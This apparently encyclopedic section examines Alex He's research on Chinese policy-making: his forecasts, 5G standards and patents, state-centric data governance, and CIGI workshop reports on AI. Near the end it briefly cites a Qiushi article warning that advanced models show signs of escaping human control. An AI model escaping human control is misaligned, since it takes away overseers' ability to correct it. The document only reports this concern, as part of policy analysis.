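Some recent critics focus on the wider economy rather than invention. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, blame China's economic governance for a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, which they believe will stop China from leading in AI. They share Alex He's doubts about the party-state but give a different reason. A country could have excellent AI companies and still gain little if the rest of its economy is too weak to use their products.

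### His forecasts and advice to Washington

In January 2022 He expected Xi to keep the institutions of top-level design after that autumn's party congress. Xi had spent five years building them and was unlikely to give them up. The forecast was correct. In 2023 the party added a Central Science and Technology Commission under its own oversight, which IGCC (2025) describes as a return to the centralized, party-led system of the Cold War. RAND, an American research organization, also finds that technology and industrial policy has become more centralized under Xi. The forecast was fairly safe, as few observers expected Xi to loosen his control.

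Alex He named He Lifeng, then head of the NDRC and a long-time ally of Xi, as a possible successor to Liu He as top economic adviser and vice premier, though he still thought Liu might stay on. About six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi was considering He Lifeng. He Lifeng became a vice premier in March 2023 and took over Liu's party office later that year.

He made several recommendations to the United States:

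- Build a network of specialists on Chinese policy-making, including researchers, congressional staff, officials, scholars from allied countries and former Chinese insiders living in the West.
- Increase exchanges between equivalent bodies, such as the White House's National Economic Council and the office of the party's financial commission.
- Meet officials at bureau and division level in the Chinese ministries, because they often start new policies and later supervise them.
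- Cooperate on climate technology, including cleaner coal and carbon capture.
- Join the trade pact that replaced the Trans-Pacific Partnership, or start a similar one with allies.
- Respond to the Belt and Road Initiative through bodies such as the World Bank, the IMF and the G20.

The trade proposal extends his earlier argument that reformers in Beijing use foreign commitments against opponents at home. China had recently applied to join the pact, and he thought that joining it too would be one of Washington's best ways to get China to follow international rules. The Biden administration did not join. The suggestion about lower-level officials follows more directly from his research, since ministries write the details that senior leaders leave out.

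He submitted all this in writing for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2022 hearing, *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*. The agenda lists him under statements for the record, while three other scholars testified on economic policy. The commission's 2022 annual report cites his statement at least three times, including on the drafting of the five-year plan. It also cites his 2020 paper at least nine times, as well as his 2018 paper.

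In its annual report, USCC asked Congress to create a centre that would translate important Chinese documents and keep them available to the public. This would address Alex He's complaint about missing and poor translations, but USCC did not attribute the idea to him, and others may have proposed it too.

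## Digital standards, data and AI

When Alex He turned to digital technology, he continued to ask how far Chinese companies and officials do what the leadership wants. He applied this question to technical standards in his April 2022 paper on the Digital Silk Road, and to data in two papers from 2023. Much of the writing on AI under his name is in CIGI's workshop reports, which summarize other people's talks.

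### How networks abroad spread standards

A phone bought in Canada works on a network in Kenya because the makers of both followed the same technical standard. For mobile networks, a consortium called 3GPP writes the specifications and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approves them. If a standard includes a company's patented invention, the patent is called standard-essential, and other manufacturers need the company's permission to use the invention and usually have to pay.

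China can argue for its standards in international standards bodies, but it can also spread them by building infrastructure abroad. Alex He studied how this works along the Belt and Road. A Chinese company that wins a contract for a mobile network or data centre builds it to the specifications it already uses. Later equipment has to be compatible, which gives the country a reason to keep those specifications. Once enough countries have done this, the standard is already established in practice, which gives China some leverage when the international bodies discuss it.

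The government has supported this. From 2008 it required projects built with Chinese aid to adopt Chinese standards in full, a rule it later relaxed. In 2014 its standards agency registered 83 Chinese standards in Turkmenistan, which saved a Chinese drilling company 15 per cent of its costs on a gas field there.

Alex He thought the last step, from wide use to an international standard, was far from automatic, because rival companies fight hard over what standards bodies approve. State Grid, a state-owned electricity company, had its standards for ultra-high-voltage lines approved internationally before the lines were widely used abroad. The lines carry power over long distances with little loss, but almost the company's only success in selling them abroad was in Brazil.

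### Private companies and 5G patents

State-owned companies led the promotion of Chinese standards in older industries such as railways and power stations. Alex He found that private companies, above all Huawei, had taken over this role in digital technology, and that they sought profit and market share. Of the 91 commercial 5G contracts that Huawei had signed by 2020, 47 were in Europe, mostly in rich western countries that were ready for the technology. A company that put Beijing's foreign policy first would probably have chosen different markets.

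His best example is a 2016 decision at 3GPP about error correction, which lets a phone repair a signal damaged on the way. Huawei held the most patents on one method, polar codes. 3GPP adopted polar codes only for control signals and chose an older method, LDPC, for the data itself, which was more valuable. According to Alex He, even other Chinese companies did not want Huawei to collect billions in fees, as the American chip company Qualcomm had done. LDPC was also proven, and it was cheaper because most of its essential patents had expired.

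The argument works less well for surveillance cameras. Alex He himself describes Hikvision, the world's largest maker of them, as state-owned, and the state partly owns its rival Dahua. Huawei's independence is also disputable because it has received state support.

Huawei held 1 per cent of the essential patents for 4G, but by January 2020 it had declared 3,147 families of 5G patents (a family covers one invention in several countries), more than any other company. Chinese companies together made 33 per cent of all declarations, ahead of Korean companies with 27 per cent, European with 17 and American with 14. However, Samsung, Nokia and LG each had more families than Huawei that at least one patent office had granted. Samsung had 1,728 and Huawei had 1,274.

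Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare essential, so a declaration does not prove that a patent is essential. Alex He compared three estimates of who held the essential patents, one by the patent-data company IPlytics, one by the firms Amplified and GreyB, and one by the patent lawyer Robert Stoll.

| Company | IPlytics (2018) | Amplified and GreyB (2020) | Stoll (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
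| Huawei | 7.9% | 19.4% | 9.4% |
| Qualcomm | 8.6% | 11.5% | not given |
| LG | 7.4% | 13.8% | not given |
| Ericsson | 6.7% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Samsung | 5.8% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Nokia | 3.5% | 12.2% | not given |

Huawei comes first in only one of the three estimates, and its share in one is more than double its share in another. He was right to call its influence significant but "far from dominant". The estimates are also old, and patent offices have had years to rule on applications pending in 2020.

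### Who runs the standards bodies

Alex He found that Europe and the United States still had more influence than China over digital standards outside 5G and connected devices. Chinese companies sold facial recognition around the world, but the United States controlled more of the secretariats that manage the drafting of AI and biometric standards. China modelled its national data centre standard on an American one. He called China's progress "something to watch but not worry about" for now.

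He also thought that Chinese companies and officials exaggerated their successes. The industry ministry and the state-owned operator China Mobile had presented a 4G standard, TD-LTE, as a Chinese invention. He called this a myth that had benefited both sides. He had found the same problem in economic policy, where officials tell their superiors what they want to hear.

One of his examples of Chinese influence is now out of date. When he wrote, Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official, headed the ITU and had signed agreements with Beijing to support the Belt and Road. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Zhao in January 2023.

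In *The Beijing Effect* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz argued that Chinese practice spreads partly because governments abroad want it. Many want digital infrastructure quickly and control over the data inside their borders, and Chinese suppliers seem to offer both. Alex He's account starts with the suppliers, but some of his evidence fits their argument. For instance, he found that operators chose between two rival standards for connected devices, such as smart meters, mainly on cost and on what their existing networks could support.

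Western dominance of the standards bodies doesn't refute the Beijing Effect, because the two accounts are about different things. Alex He counted patents, proposals and posts in standards bodies. Those counts would not include a government that copies Chinese rules on storing data within the country, or one that buys a Chinese surveillance system and learns to police with it.

### State-centric data governance

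In October 2019 the Communist Party declared data a "factor of production", like land, labour, capital and technology. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council followed with *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2022), a policy meant to create a market in data. Companies would have separate rights to hold data, to process it and to sell products made from it.

In his 2023 paper, Alex He called China's system state-centric because its rules serve two state goals, economic growth and national security, at the expense of people's privacy. China does have a privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which he traced partly to the European Union's data protection regulation and partly to growing complaints in China about the misuse of personal data. The law limits what companies may do and resembles the European rules in some ways.

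Alex He objected that the 2021 privacy law largely does not bind the state. Article 35 of the Data Security Law, from the same year, covers access to data for national security or criminal investigation. In his view, this gives the government unilateral access, so the privacy law's promises are not credible as protection against the state.

Alex He and Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS went further in a draft conference paper, *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (2023), stating that the privacy law puts no constraints on the state's ability to harvest citizens' data. This is too strong a reading of the text. The law's section on state bodies requires them to stay within their legal powers and normally to tell people what they are collecting. But they need not tell anyone if doing so would get in the way of their duties, and Article 35 does not require a court's permission. Creemers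 (2022) was more accurate in *China's emerging data protection framework*, writing that the law creates no "meaningful constraints" on the state.

Shenzhen's rules define public data as anything that public agencies produce in the course of their work. Alex He and Arcesati pointed out that a data product made from public data could contain personal information, and that the city's data exchange could sell the product without the consent of the people concerned.

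### Sending data abroad

Cross-border data transfers are a good test of the dual goal of growth and security, because the two conflict there. A carmaker with factories in China and Germany needs to move data between them, but the Chinese authorities worry about what a foreign government could learn from that data.

The Data Security Law sorts data into ordinary, important and core national data, with stricter rules at each higher level. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews exports of sensitive data and can block them. Officials left "important" vague, so companies could not always tell whether they needed a review. The CAC also had good reason to be cautious. In their report on CIGI's first workshop, He and colleagues noted that it is not responsible for developing the digital economy, which is the job of other ministries.

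The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021, and days later the CAC opened a review. A year later the regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for collecting personal information illegally. He and Arcesati reported a widespread belief that the authorities' real fear was that American regulators would get hold of sensitive data, which would mean they used a privacy offence to punish a security risk.

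He and Arcesati also studied an attempt to make data exports easier. The Shenzhen Data Exchange, a state-backed marketplace, began brokering sales to foreign buyers. In its first deal, a foreign hedge fund paid 5 million yuan for data drawn from Chinese news reports. This was presumably one of the easier cases, because the data was already public. The seller still had to submit its approvals, a law firm had to give an opinion, and the exchange then did its own security review. By March 2023 the exchange had completed only 16 cross-border deals.

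In autumn 2023 the CAC proposed to exempt many routine transfers, including those for manufacturing and academic work, and to let companies treat data as ordinary unless a regulator had declared it important. He and Arcesati saw this as a sign that parts of the government thought security rules were hurting growth. The CAC adopted a version of the proposal in March 2024. Su (2025) also finds the rules more flexible since 2023, though the security review remains, and few other countries' data laws have anything like it. The goals Alex He identified remain, but Beijing has moved some way back towards growth.

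### Is there one data state?

Other researchers describe China's digital governance as less centralized than the term "state-centric" can suggest. Lee (2022), in *Cyberspace Governance in China*, describes institutions with overlapping duties. Zuo (2023), in *China's Data Strategies*, lists fragmentation among the problems that Chinese data policy has to deal with. Liu and Wang begin *One data state, two data logics* with the National Data Bureau, which Beijing created in 2023 to bring data management together. The government would hardly have needed the bureau if control had already been central. Even then, the CAC kept responsibility for security, while the new bureau went to the state planning agency.

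The problem has persisted since the reform. The Atlantic Council (2026) finds that several agencies have overlapping powers over health and biometric data, and calls uncertainty a "defining feature" of the regime. But it also finds that Beijing treats such data as both an economic resource and a security asset, which matches the dual goal Alex He describes. Cory (2026), in testimony to the USCC, places more emphasis on top-down direction and describes a sustained, state-led strategy.

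Some of the best evidence of disorder comes from Alex He's own work. With Arcesati, he cited an official estimate that government offices held more than 80 per cent of the country's data. Local governments had opened over 670 websites to share their data, but nearly 85 per cent of what they published was incomplete, and most departments had set up the sites only to satisfy their superiors. Some rules also began locally. Guizhou province passed a law on data trading in 2016, six years before the central government's plan.

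The two views are compatible. Chinese law leaves officials largely free to take citizens' data, but those officials may refuse to share it with other government offices. Alex He's argument holds up on privacy, which depends on how freely officials can take data. But because they may not share it, the leadership may not be able to use everything the state collects.

### Alex He's own work on AI

He and Arcesati doubted the common argument that China will win in AI because it has so many people and so few limits on collecting their data. Success depends on whether the right data reaches the people who need it. Records of train journeys, for example, help a maker of railway equipment but are useless for teaching a weapon to track a target.

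Alex He and Arcesati looked at a marketplace in Shanxi province that specialized in data for training AI. It drew on a centre that the internet company Baidu had set up with the provincial government, where 5,000 people labelled images and recordings by hand. One product contained conversations between people and their cars in Cantonese, Sichuanese and Taiwanese-accented Mandarin, from 5,300 speakers. The marketplace had 261 AI products, but they found its technology immature and its sources limited.

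In his paper on standards, Alex He had rated China's position in AI chips more favourably. He wrote that China was overtaking the United States in chip patents and that the Chinese company Cambricon had a larger portfolio than Nvidia. But Nvidia went on to dominate the market, so patent counts were a poor guide to who made the better chips.

### What the workshops recorded

At CIGI's first workshop, in November 2022, the AI discussion was largely about China's new rules for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see online. Alex He and colleagues recorded that the rules let users switch off personalized recommendations, a right that went further than European law at the time. The same rules required algorithms to promote "positive energy" without defining the term, which gave censors wide discretion.

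The third workshop, on 19 November 2024, covered generative AI and digital currencies. The speakers on AI were Wendy Chang of MERICS, the journalist Zeyi Yang, Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University, William Hannas of Georgetown University and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. Alex He attended but was not on the agenda. The report does not attribute its points to individuals, so none can safely be credited to him.

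Alex He and colleagues reported that Chinese models were closing in on the best American ones. They wrote that American limits on chip sales had done little harm so far but could do more in the long run. Likely ways to catch up were releasing models openly, building on other people's, and using mixture-of-experts designs, which save computing power by running only part of the model for each task. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, an open mixture-of-experts model.

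This forecast has held up well. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American systems. How much Chinese developers have relied on other companies' models is now a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official called this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

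The report's other prediction is harder to assess. It described Chinese research on brain-inspired AI, which tries to reproduce the brain's workings in software, as a second path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can). At least 30 institutes were working on it, and 84 per cent of about 100 Chinese scientists surveyed expected it to overtake other approaches. Hannas has published on this research, so the passage probably owes a lot to him. The report warned that the West was not pursuing alternatives in case its main approach failed. Two years later, the Chinese systems that compete with American ones are still large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

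### Safety, red lines and the AI law

According to He and colleagues, China's safety rules were more about regime stability than safe algorithms. But the report also described Chinese research on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and proposals that companies spend 10 to 20 per cent of their resources on safety, ethics and governance. Prominent Chinese experts wanted "red lines" that no AI system may cross. Workshop participants discussed these red lines as a basis for an international agreement under which governments would jointly define the worst cases and set up early warnings for them.

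The two pictures probably come from different speakers, and both were partly true in 2024. The rules on content were binding, while much of the work on extreme risks was still research and advice. Since then the party has taken these risks more seriously, at least in print. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in the party's theory journal Qiushi (November 2026), warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A desire to protect the regime does not explain this warning very well.

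The report wrongly places an understanding between Xi Jinping and President Biden on AI and nuclear weapons at a 2024 summit in San Francisco. The Asia-Pacific summit was in San Francisco in 2023 and in Lima in 2024. The two leaders agreed in Lima, three days before the workshop, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

It also misleadingly says that China was preparing two comprehensive AI laws. The titles it gives belong to drafts that Chinese scholars had published as suggestions, one of them written by a group led by CASS, Alex He's former academy. The State Council did plan to send an AI bill to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, but left it out of its 2025 plan. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the article took effect in January 2026.

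As of December 2026, China still seems to have no single AI law, and regulates the technology through separate rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generated content. A law may be closer. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026) reports that the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.
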